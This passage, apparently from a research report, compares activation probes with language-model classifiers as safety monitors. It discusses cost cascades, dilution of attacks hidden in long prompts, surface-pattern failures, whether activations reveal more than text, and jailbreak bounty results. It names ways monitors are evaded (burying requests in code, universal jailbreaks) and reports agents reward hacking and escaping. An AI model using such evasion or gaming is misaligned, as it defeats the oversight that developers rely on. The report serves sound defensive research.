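OpenAI hasn't published the share of traffic it escalates to the second stage. If it matched Anthropic's 5.5%, checking for missed cases would raise the share of traffic that the second stage reads to 10.2%, nearly doubling that stage's cost.

OpenAI doesn't use the probes on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for its most advanced models, or on its internal use of its coding agent, Codex. It pays for the AI reviewer to check all of this work, so the probes save it nothing there. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, but the replay tested the monitoring as a whole, so it's unclear how much the probes contributed.

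*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, by Booth, reported that Anthropic was still using probes as guardrails in November 2026. Goodfire, a start-up that has built probes for open models, sells an interpretability platform called Silico to other companies. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, or getting credit for a task without doing what its designers wanted. Goodfire's researchers argue that using a second language model to check every transcript is slow and far too expensive, and they propose probes instead. This is a vendor's assessment, since Goodfire sells such tools.

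Goodfire studied three large open models, including Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. That is about 39 times as many as the largest model in Wu and Wei's experiments. On three common tests for AI agents, the models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of attempts. Goodfire uses a broad definition of reward hacking that includes copying a memorised solution when the instructions call for original work.

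Rates this high remove most of the advantage of a cascade. If half of all attempts involve reward hacking and the probe catches 90% of those, it escalates at least 45% of the traffic even with no false alarms. At a rate of 96%, it escalates at least 86%, so the second stage costs nearly as much as it would without a probe. A developer then has to act on the probe's output alone, send only a sample to the second stage, or use the alarms to find and fix the tasks that reward cheating. Goodfire's researchers suggest the last option, and also pausing training runs in which a model has started to cheat.

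## What happens when real inputs differ from the training data?

A probe can do well on test examples that resemble its training data and still fail in use. Users write longer prompts than the engineers collected, spread a request over several messages, or ask harmless questions in alarming words. Researchers call this mismatch between training data and real inputs a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did the most detailed study of how it affects probes. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Standard probe designs missed most of these requests in very long prompts, but combining the token scores in a different way largely fixed the problem.

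### Google's training and test data

Requests for help with cyberattacks are hard to classify because they look much like legitimate security work and somewhat like ordinary programming. Nearly all of the 3,175 prompts in the training set were short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data differ from the training data. The ordinary traffic came from one Google product in the training set and from another in the tests. They also set each probe's threshold using ordinary prompts unrelated to programming, then tested the probe on programming prompts.

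The biggest difference was length, since the standard training set contained no long prompts. Each long prompt consisted of a short request surrounded by enough code from public repositories to bring it close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A harmful request could appear at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

| Test data | Similar data in training? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
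| Ordinary short prompts | Yes | 50 |
| Ordinary long prompts | No | 50 |
| Harmless questions about security | Yes | 2 |
| Harmless conversations about security | Yes | 2 |
| Short attacks | Yes | 5 |
| Long attacks | No | 5 |
| Attacks over several turns | Very little | 5 |

Two more sets of attacks, also with a weight of 5, contain requests that someone disguised to evade detection.

The weights determine how much each kind of error counts towards a single figure, the weighted error:

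weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary short prompts counts as much as ten points of misses on one of the attack sets. Ordinary prompts get this heavy weight because harmful requests are rare. Kramár and colleagues were more willing to accept false alarms on security questions, such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked.

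### Attacks buried in long prompts

Even with its learned weights, the attention probe missed 88% of the long attacks, not much better than the linear probe that uses the mean, which missed 99%.

A small example shows why learned weights aren't enough. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens, each with a score of 4 before the sigmoid function, and every other token scores −2. The system flags a prompt if the combined score is above zero. The attention probe gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one.

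| Length of prompt | Mean | Attention-weighted mean | Highest mean of any 10 neighbouring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.4 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 tokens | −1.9 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 900,000 tokens | −2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |

The attention probe works on inputs of 1,000 tokens. At 900,000 tokens, the harmful tokens have a combined weight of about 3,000 and the ordinary ones about 900,000, so the harmful request barely affects the average.

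The last column corresponds roughly to the design that Kramár and colleagues selected. That design computes an attention-weighted average over each run of 10 tokens and takes the highest average, which text elsewhere in the prompt cannot dilute. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks. Another of their designs, MultiMax, missed 0.4%. It has several scoring rules, called heads, and adds up the highest score that each head gives to any token. Both designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, so neither is a linear probe.

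Taking a maximum causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in ten million gets a very high score by accident, this affects about 0.01% of prompts with 1,000 tokens but 8.6% of prompts with 900,000. MultiMax showed a similar pattern, flagging 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 7.8% of long ones. A version with 20 heads instead of 10 flagged 82% of the long ones. In the rolling-window design, a stray high-scoring token usually shares its window with nine harmless tokens, and that probe flagged 1.2% of the long prompts.

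Dilution also matters at more ordinary lengths. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors of invented facts in a model's answers. On one model, taking the maximum beat taking the mean by 8.1 points of AUROC (on a 100-point scale) when answers were limited to 256 tokens, and by 12.1 points when they were limited to 1,024.

The obvious alternative is to train on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of the long attacks, so the ordinary design can learn the task. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory and the software had to keep moving data in and out. That might be acceptable for a single probe, but less so for a team that trains 100 copies of each design or searches through many designs.

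Google searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. The search also arrived at designs based on maximums, and the best one missed 4.8% of the long attacks. This result is slightly less impressive than it looks because the search scored candidates partly on long prompts, although the probes never trained on them.

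Probe design mattered much less when the test data resembled the training data. On a set of public classification tasks of this kind, the plain attention probe did as well as any of the newer designs. An engineer who compared probes only on such tasks would not have learned that the plain attention probe misses 88% of long attacks.

### Probes against Gemini as a classifier

Kramár and colleagues also prompted three Gemini models to classify the same requests. The table gives error rates in percent, in order of weighted error.

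| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 2.38 |
| Rolling-window probe, using maximums after training | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 22.0 | 2.50 |
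| AlphaEvolve's best probe | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 2.53 |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 3.71 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.35 |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.63 |

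In the table, Flash and Pro have a lower weighted error than every probe. This contradicts the claim in the paper's text that one probe, the rolling-window design that uses maximums after training, outperforms all the language models.

The last column also doesn't match the stated weights. The published error rates reproduce it only if each set of attacks has a weight of 2 instead of 5. With a weight of 5, Flash's weighted error is about 3.1%, the same rolling-window probe's is 3.6% and Pro's is 4.1%. Flash still has the lowest error, but the rolling-window probe and the one trained on long prompts move ahead of Pro.

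When Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of the weight, the selected probe's weighted error was 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The probe did better partly because engineers can adjust its threshold to suit the weights they choose, whereas the prompted models only answered yes or no. The safest conclusion is that the best probes and the two larger Gemini models are about equally good at this task, and that their ranking depends on how a company weighs misses against false alarms.

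A single weighted error figure can hide a serious weakness. The plain attention probe has a lower weighted error than MultiMax because it raised no false alarms on long ordinary prompts, but it misses nearly nine in ten long attacks, while MultiMax misses almost none. An attacker who learned of this weakness could exploit it by pasting a request into a large amount of code.

### The errors that remain

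The new designs solved most of the length problem but not the others. The selected probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts with something harmless or ambiguous and becomes openly malicious later. Flash's miss rate was about half that. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, so the result is weak evidence of how well a probe trained on more could do.

The selected probe wrongly flagged fewer harmless security questions than Flash did (6.7% against 14.1%) and fewer harmless conversations about security (11.5% against 19.7%). The probe had an advantage because it had trained on similar questions, while Flash worked only from a prompt. The samples are also small. The published rates for the conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set had 61 conversations and that the probe flagged 7 of them and Flash flagged 12.

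Even so, a company that blocked every request the probe flagged would refuse about one in fifteen legitimate security questions. These refusals would mainly affect defenders, who ask such questions as part of their work to make software safer.

Google's cascade reduces the errors by sending doubtful cases to Flash. The probe alone clears prompts with a low score and flags those with a high score. When Flash classified the remaining 8%, the weighted error was lower than for either classifier alone. An appendix to the paper gives the share as about 3%, which fits better with the reported saving of about 50-fold. Sending more cases to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The evidence for the cascade's improvement is fairly weak, though, because the error bars overlap and Kramár and colleagues chose the best operating point using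 results on the test data.

### Probes trained on synthetic conversations

McKenzie and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about distribution shift. They trained their probes for high-stakes conversations only on text written by the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o first invented situations, then wrote messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. The researchers removed ambiguous examples and those that a word-counting classifier could label too easily from words such as "trivial".

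They then tested the probes on six existing datasets of quite different text, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests to an assistant that uses software tools. The best probes averaged an AUROC of more than 0.91 in these tests.

The two studies used different measures, so this result isn't directly comparable to the 99% miss rate of Google's simplest probe, though it looks much better. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can stay high even if a threshold chosen on the training data no longer works. The tests also contained nothing like Google's million-token prompts. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe could have scored well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, whether or not those labels were correct. This concern is modest because people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the labels.

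In the same study, adding just 32 labelled examples from the same source as the test data improved the probes considerably, and with enough such examples they outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic data remained useful even when 256 real examples were available. McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune the external classifiers on the same examples, so we don't know whether those would have improved as much. This remedy also requires engineers to notice that the inputs have changed and to find some harmful cases among them.

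About 100 hand-written prompts revealed more specific weaknesses, including the false alarm over the word "emergency". Ethical language could instead lead to a missed detection, as it did with a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering". Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a serious request. The dilution problem also appeared within a single sentence. Asking for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people in the street could score lower than asking for the instructions alone.

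In one case, the probe wrongly rated a text as low-stakes because it put most of its attention on the words "research" and "purposes", even though it gave the word "jammer" a high score.

### Alarming words and familiar phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for malicious requests mostly learn surface patterns like these. They trained probes to tell a collection of malicious prompts from a collection of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same collections, but they recognised between 0% and 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection.

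The researchers ran three further experiments to find the cause. In the first, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually scored above 95% on the original collections, so the probes could have scored well there without detecting meaning. The researchers then had a language model replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests. When the language model also rephrased them, accuracy returned to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had learned the phrasing typical of the malicious collections. Finally, the probes wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

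The experiments show how badly a probe can fail, but their set-up made failure likely. The malicious and ordinary prompts came from separate collections, and style alone was enough to tell them apart. Wu and Wei's minimal pairs remove most of these shortcuts. Harmless training examples should therefore resemble the harmful ones in every respect except harmfulness. The main probes also read only the last token, a design that did poorly for McKenzie and colleagues too. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can collapse even when the probe still ranks prompts partly correctly.

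Larger models did not reliably help in Wang and colleagues' tests. Probes trained on one of the malicious collections detected 29% of HarmBench on Llama 3.1 at 8 billion parameters and 13% at 70 billion. On Gemma 3, the figure fell from 30% at 4 billion parameters to 17% at 27 billion. The improvement with size that Wu and Wei measured may therefore depend on training data that rules out shortcuts. If a shortcut is available, using a larger model may just make it clearer in the activations that the probe reads.

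More training data can also help. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes probes that detect when an AI agent has read hidden instructions planted by an attacker. As the training set grew, the gap between the probes' AUROC on their training data and on unfamiliar types of attack shrank. Probes trained in one language also worked well in another.

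Another approach changes the probe's input. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by comparing it with the activations of a fixed set of reference examples. This method raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 when the researchers trained a probe on one collection of maths problems and tested it on another. It made almost no difference between two collections of harmful and toxic text, where AUROC was about 0.78 with or without it. Transfer to related data was not reliable in either case.

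### When the model changes instead of the text

Changing a model can also produce activations unlike those its probe was trained on. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models without changing the probes.

Storing the model's weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, reduced the probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning the model caused a drop that large in at least 43% of cases, and in 14% the probe ended with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, while those that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them rarely deteriorated much.

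The information usually survived, since new probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning had shifted the activations away from the direction that the old probe measured. Duan corrected for the shift without new labels by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it in the repair experiment. This partly answers Byrnes and Sotala's open question about whether a probe would survive small changes to the model. It often doesn't, but it is easy to repair. It is unknown whether this holds for much larger models or for a model that keeps learning while in use.

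### Do external classifiers have the same problems?

An external classifier reads only text, so changes to the monitored model's activations don't affect it, but long inputs do. In Google's tests, Flash Lite missed 55% of the long attacks and Pro missed 13%, while the selected probe missed 3%.

In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger studied the problem in records of AI coding agents. These records often exceed 500,000 tokens. They asked three leading language models, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, to find dangerous actions such as an agent disabling a firewall. The models missed these actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Actions in the middle of a record were the hardest to find. One model, working without extended reasoning, detected 5% of the dangerous actions when 500,000 harmless tokens came before the action and 100,000 came after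 it.

Newer models have since replaced these three, but smaller classifiers built specifically for safety have the same weakness. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 of them on harmful text hidden among harmless Wikipedia passages. On average, they caught 76% of the harmful texts in inputs of about 250 words and 25% in inputs of 32,000 words. When copies of the harmful text filled all 32,000 words, the classifiers caught 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length itself. As the harmless text grew, the classifiers' attention to the harmful part fell to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level.

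Some classifiers got much worse than others. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86% to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's fell only from 84% to 69%. Splitting the input into chunks and classifying each one separately improved detection. This is similar to the probe's rolling window and probably has the same drawback, since each chunk is another chance for a false alarm.

Martin and Roger found partial remedies for their larger models too. Inserting reminders to look for dangerous actions improved detection of obvious attacks but not subtle ones. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on records with planted attacks helped a lot on very similar records but gave no clear improvement on a different kind. A large language model can therefore learn a narrow version of the task, just as a probe can.

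Martin and Roger also had success with checking a record repeatedly as it grew, so that the monitor saw each action while it was still recent. Each extra check by an external classifier takes more computation, so they considered checking only some of the steps. A probe can check every step with almost no extra computation, provided the engineers combine the scores in a way that doesn't let low scores from ordinary steps hide the high scores from an attack.

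## Do activations reveal anything that the text does not?

A company might read its model's activations to save computation, or to learn something that no reader could learn from the transcript, such as whether the model would have answered differently without a hint from the user. A probe that detected only what a good external classifier detects would still be useful because it would take less computation.

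Apart from rounding differences, a model's weights and the text it processes fully determine its activations. The activations can't reveal anything about the user that the transcript lacks, but they can reveal something about the model, such as what it knows or how close it came to giving another answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) argues that a monitor reading activations can outperform a transcript monitor only on claims that the transcript does not settle. A message that asks how to make a nerve agent settles what the user wants, so in principle a probe for harmful requests has no extra information to use. It may still outperform an external classifier that misinterprets the message.

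### The original run against a replay

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, tested monitors on questions that the transcript does not settle. In their sycophancy task, a model reads a forum post whose author asks whether they behaved badly, then answers A or B without writing any reasoning. The model gets each post twice, once with a neutral question and once with a hint about what the user thinks. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and trained monitors to tell whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. Every transcript therefore shows the model agreeing with a hint, so monitors can't use the agreement to tell the cases apart.

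In the prompt-injection task, an AI agent decides whether to accept a proposed software change. The data it retrieves includes a planted note with a claim that a human reviewer has approved the change and an instruction to accept it. The monitor receives only runs in which the agent accepted the change, and has to classify whether the agent would have rejected it without the note.

Each monitor is a small set of extra weights inside the monitored model that turns on only after the interaction has ended. The model then answers a yes-or-no question about what it did, and the extra weights can use stored results from every layer and token. This takes more computation than a linear probe, but makes a monitor less likely to fail by reading the wrong layer. As a check, the researchers either added a random vector to one model's activations or subtracted it. The monitors learned to distinguish the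 two cases, although nothing in the text depended on the vector's sign.

The main experiment compares monitors trained on the original run with monitors trained on altered versions of it. In one version, another model paraphrased the post. In another, the wording stayed the same but the whole conversation appeared inside a single message. In the last, the conversation kept its wording and layout but followed a notice saying that it was a replay. The same model processed every version, and each monitor had to predict what happened in the original run. These are the AUROCs for sycophancy, averaged over five training runs:

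| What the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with a notice | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reformatted as one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Original run, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

Before rounding, the original run's lead over the best altered version ranges from 0.004 to 0.014. On the software task, which the researchers ran only on the two smaller models, the lead is about 0.01. For Gemma-4-12B on sycophancy, the lead is too small to distinguish from chance.

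The probe had little error left with the reformatted text, so the original run's lead of 0.014 on Qwen3-32B removes about a third of that error. On the other three models, the original run removes between about a seventh and a quarter.

All the monitors in the experiment read activations of the same model, so it doesn't compare activations with text alone. It does show that someone with a copy of the model and a transcript could run the transcript through the model again and learn nearly as much as from the original activations. On these tasks, the original activations are useful mainly because they save that second pass.

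### Where the original run helped more

In roughly 15% of the sycophancy examples, paraphrasing the post changed whether the hint had made a difference. The model's unprompted opinion depended on the exact wording, so these are probably borderline cases, where even a reader who understands the post can't guess what the model would have answered. Every monitor did worse on them, but the monitor trained on the original run was still the best on all four models, often by a larger margin than on the other examples.

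Oldfield and colleagues also tried a much simpler signal, the gap between the probabilities that the model gave to its two possible answers. If the model chose the hinted answer with a probability of 55%, the hint could easily have changed its choice, whereas at 99% it would probably have chosen that answer anyway. This signal requires no trained monitor, yet its AUROC on sycophancy was between 0.92 and 0.96. Its AUROC was up to 0.275 lower on examples where paraphrasing mattered than on the others. On the software task, its AUROC was only 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, but for Gemma-4-12B it was slightly higher than the trained monitor's.

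The original run also helped one model's monitor predict the effect of a hint the model had not yet seen, so the advantage doesn't come only from traces of the model giving in to a hint. But every task had only two possible answers, and we don't know whether the results carry over to agents that work for hours.

### Comparisons with readers of the text

Several recent studies compared activation methods with text alone and found no consistent gain from using activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined methods in which a second model translates activations into sentences. The methods had to answer simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, two of these methods averaged 64% and 38% correct, while the same model given only the text averaged 64%.

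They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most of the questions, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as good as those from the better translation method. The translations may therefore have contained little more than the input text and what the translating model had already learned. In another test, the monitored model had learned facts about invented people that the translating model had not learned. Neither method recovered any of these facts.

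*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit like this one, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools did not improve the predictions of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

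The tools' output usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. Similar tools had helped in earlier studies of models trained to hide a secret or an unusual goal, where a concept could stand out in the activations because it appeared nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary conversations, the cause is usually in the prompt, where Opus can read it.

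These are general-purpose tools, and a probe trained for one property might do better. In the closest test of ordinary linear probes, *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that read the same question. Overall, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Different models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so activations that predict one model's success also predict another's.

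When the researchers looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations were about 5% better on factual questions but still gave no advantage on mathematics. This makes sense if factual answers depend on what a particular model remembers, while any capable reader can see how hard a maths problem is. Like the borderline sycophancy cases, the result suggests that average scores can hide a real but narrow advantage.

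Some comparisons favour probes more clearly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested probes on financial questions that a model had answered the same way eight times in a row. A linear probe detected the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best single signal from the model's outputs reached 0.55 to 0.63. Checking the 20% of answers that the probe scored as most likely to be wrong would catch 45% of one model's errors, compared with 38% for a trained combination of output signals. The probe lost its advantage when applied to a different set of financial questions.

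Comparisons between probes and text monitors are easy to misinterpret because probes have usually been trained on labelled examples and text monitors often have not. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which studies when a recruited AI agent gives in, text monitors did far worse than a probe even when they read the agent's reasoning. But the monitors weren't trained on the task, so the gap doesn't measure the value of activations alone. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares probes with a trained text classifier that counts words. The probes did only modestly better before the model reasoned, and much better afterwards. But the classifier read only the prompt, so some of the later gain may come from reasoning that a text monitor could also have read.

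### Different mistakes

Adding a probe to a text classifier can help even if the probe detects nothing that the text doesn't reveal, as long as the two fail on different cases. Cunningham and colleagues compared how their probe and two external classifiers of different sizes ranked the same set of past jailbreak attempts. The probe's rankings correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. The probe and the larger classifier together also stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two external classifiers did together.

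Low correlation helps because averaging cancels errors only if they differ. Suppose two equally good classifiers have random errors of the same size in their scores, with correlation *r* between the errors. The error variance of their average is (1 + *r*)/2 times that of either classifier alone, so averaging halves the variance if the errors are independent (*r* = 0) and doesn't reduce it if they are identical (*r* = 1).

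To see the effect on detection, suppose the scores follow bell curves and harmful texts score three standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the average catches:

| Correlation between errors | Harmful texts caught |
|---|---|
| 1 (same as one classifier) | 75% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 90% |
| 0 | 97% |

These correlations are only illustrative. The improvement doesn't cost any extra false alarms, whereas flagging everything that either classifier flags would increase them.

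Low correlation isn't valuable in itself, since random numbers are uncorrelated with any classifier. But the probe was nearly as accurate as the larger external classifier, so it did contribute information. It was also more accurate than the smaller external classifier, which may explain part of its advantage when combined with another classifier.

Language models that read the same text often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If this also holds for safety classifiers, adding a second text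 classifier may help less as models improve.

The probe could fail on different attacks from the two external classifiers simply because it is built differently. The classifiers share a developer and a training method, and both are full language models, while the probe is a weighted sum over the activations of a different model. The difference in failures therefore doesn't show that the probe used information absent from the text. Combining them is useful to a company that wants to stop jailbreaks, whether or not it did.

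### When a probe is the better choice

Joshua Engels, who worked on Google's probes for Gemini, thinks that a language model is the right tool for most classification tasks. He sees four possible reasons to use a probe instead. The clearest is that reading existing activations takes little compute. Another is safety, when the model's output may not be trustworthy, as with deception. The other two concern knowledge that a model has but is hard to get by asking. Engineers may struggle to describe in a prompt exactly what they want to detect, but they can convey it with labelled examples. The model may also be bad at stating how confident it is, while a probe can measure its confidence more accurately.

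The sycophancy results illustrate this last difficulty. When Qwen3-14B was asked directly whether the hint had changed its answer, its replies had an AUROC of 0.64, while a trained monitor reading the same run reached 0.96. The model contained the relevant information, but its replies did not reliably reflect it. The monitor's advantage is over prompting, but not necessarily over every use of text, because engineers can also train an external text classifier on labelled examples.

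### Which benefit the counterexample needs

A linear probe can save computation without detecting anything that a careful reader would miss, as long as activations represent the text's content clearly enough for a simple classifier to use. The finding that a model can reconstruct text from activations is therefore encouraging for companies that want to screen text cheaply, even though it is discouraging for researchers who want to learn what a model is thinking. If larger models represent text at least as clearly, probes can keep saving computation as models grow.

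Whether activations reveal more than the text matters more if probes are to replace oversight that engineers lose, for example when models stop writing out their reasoning. Oldfield and colleagues did not study how the benefit of the original run changes with model size. On sycophancy, its lead rose from 0.010 on the smaller model to 0.014 on the larger one for Qwen3, and from 0.004 to 0.009 for Gemma-4, but these differences are within the margin of error. The evidence that probes can do a text classifier's work with little compute is much stronger than the evidence that they can do work no text classifier could.

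## How do probes hold up against users who adapt?

The newest defences that include a probe have been harder for attackers to beat than earlier ones, but determined attackers still get past them. Most of the evidence comes from tests of whole systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the probe. Nobody seems to have measured whether probes become harder to beat as the monitored model grows.

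### What a fixed test leaves out

A test on stored attacks measures the share that a classifier misses, but a real attacker tries different methods, drops those that fail and keeps using one that works. Suppose a test set contains equal numbers of attacks from 100 methods, and a classifier blocks every attack from 98 of the methods and none from the other two. Its miss rate is 2%. An attacker who tries the methods in random order needs about 34 tries on average to find one that works, and can then get through every time, as can anyone the attacker tells.

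The all-layer probe of Cunningham and colleagues let roughly 1.4% of attacks succeed on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers. That is a good score, but the attackers were not trying to beat this probe.

Such results can mislead, as the history of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers shows. Anthropic reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Nearly 185 people then spent about 3,000 hours attacking the system without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works across all or most of a set of forbidden questions, according to VentureBeat. In a later public challenge, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. One team passed all the levels with a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline one, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.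 The two tests used different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the failure to find a universal jailbreak in the first test clearly didn't mean that none existed.

### Anthropic's bounty programme

For Constitutional Classifiers++, the cascade that starts with a probe, Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack the system. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions, and a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on all eight.

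| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

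The cascade with a probe has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but one success is too few to measure a rate accurately. If attempts succeed independently, 198,000 attempts at the oldest system's rate would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for the cascade of two language models, they would produce 1.7 on average, and one or none about half the time. The cascade with a probe is therefore probably an improvement over the oldest system, but the test can't show whether replacing the small language model with a probe made the system any harder to beat.

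The conditions also changed between tests. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. The better guidance probably helped attackers, while the lower rewards for partial successes may have led them to report fewer. The systems also protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that robustness depends much more on the classifiers than on the model.

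The zero in the third row covers only the bounty programme, where 569,000 attempts produced no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two language models. Expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. The cascade with a probe has so far also withstood bounty testing, but with about a third as many attempts.

Attackers' success also depends on what they can see. An ordinary user sees only whether the system refused, but Anthropic gave US and UK government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Anthropic also found that long collaborations uncovered more complex vulnerabilities than single evaluations did.

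Some circumstances favour the defender. A company can suspend an account after repeated flags, whereas Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful. Two attacks on the oldest system reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The researchers warn that this loss varies, so attackers may find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

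A jailbreak can be serious without being universal. Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Mythos. The company described the jailbreak that prompted a US government response as potentially "narrow, non-universal".

AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours over multiple generations of models. These results are for complete sets of safeguards, which developers improved while also changing the models.

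### Probes and language models against the same attacks

Anthropic argues that probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Its bounty programme didn't test this claim, since participants attacked the whole system. Google's experiments with Gemini are more informative because Kramár and colleagues tested both probes and prompted language models on the same disguised requests for help with cyberattacks.

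They used two collections of attacks. The first combined a set of harmful requests with publicly known jailbreaks. For the second, which they call adaptive red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests to disguise them, and an automated check confirmed that the replies were still harmful. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each classifier missed.

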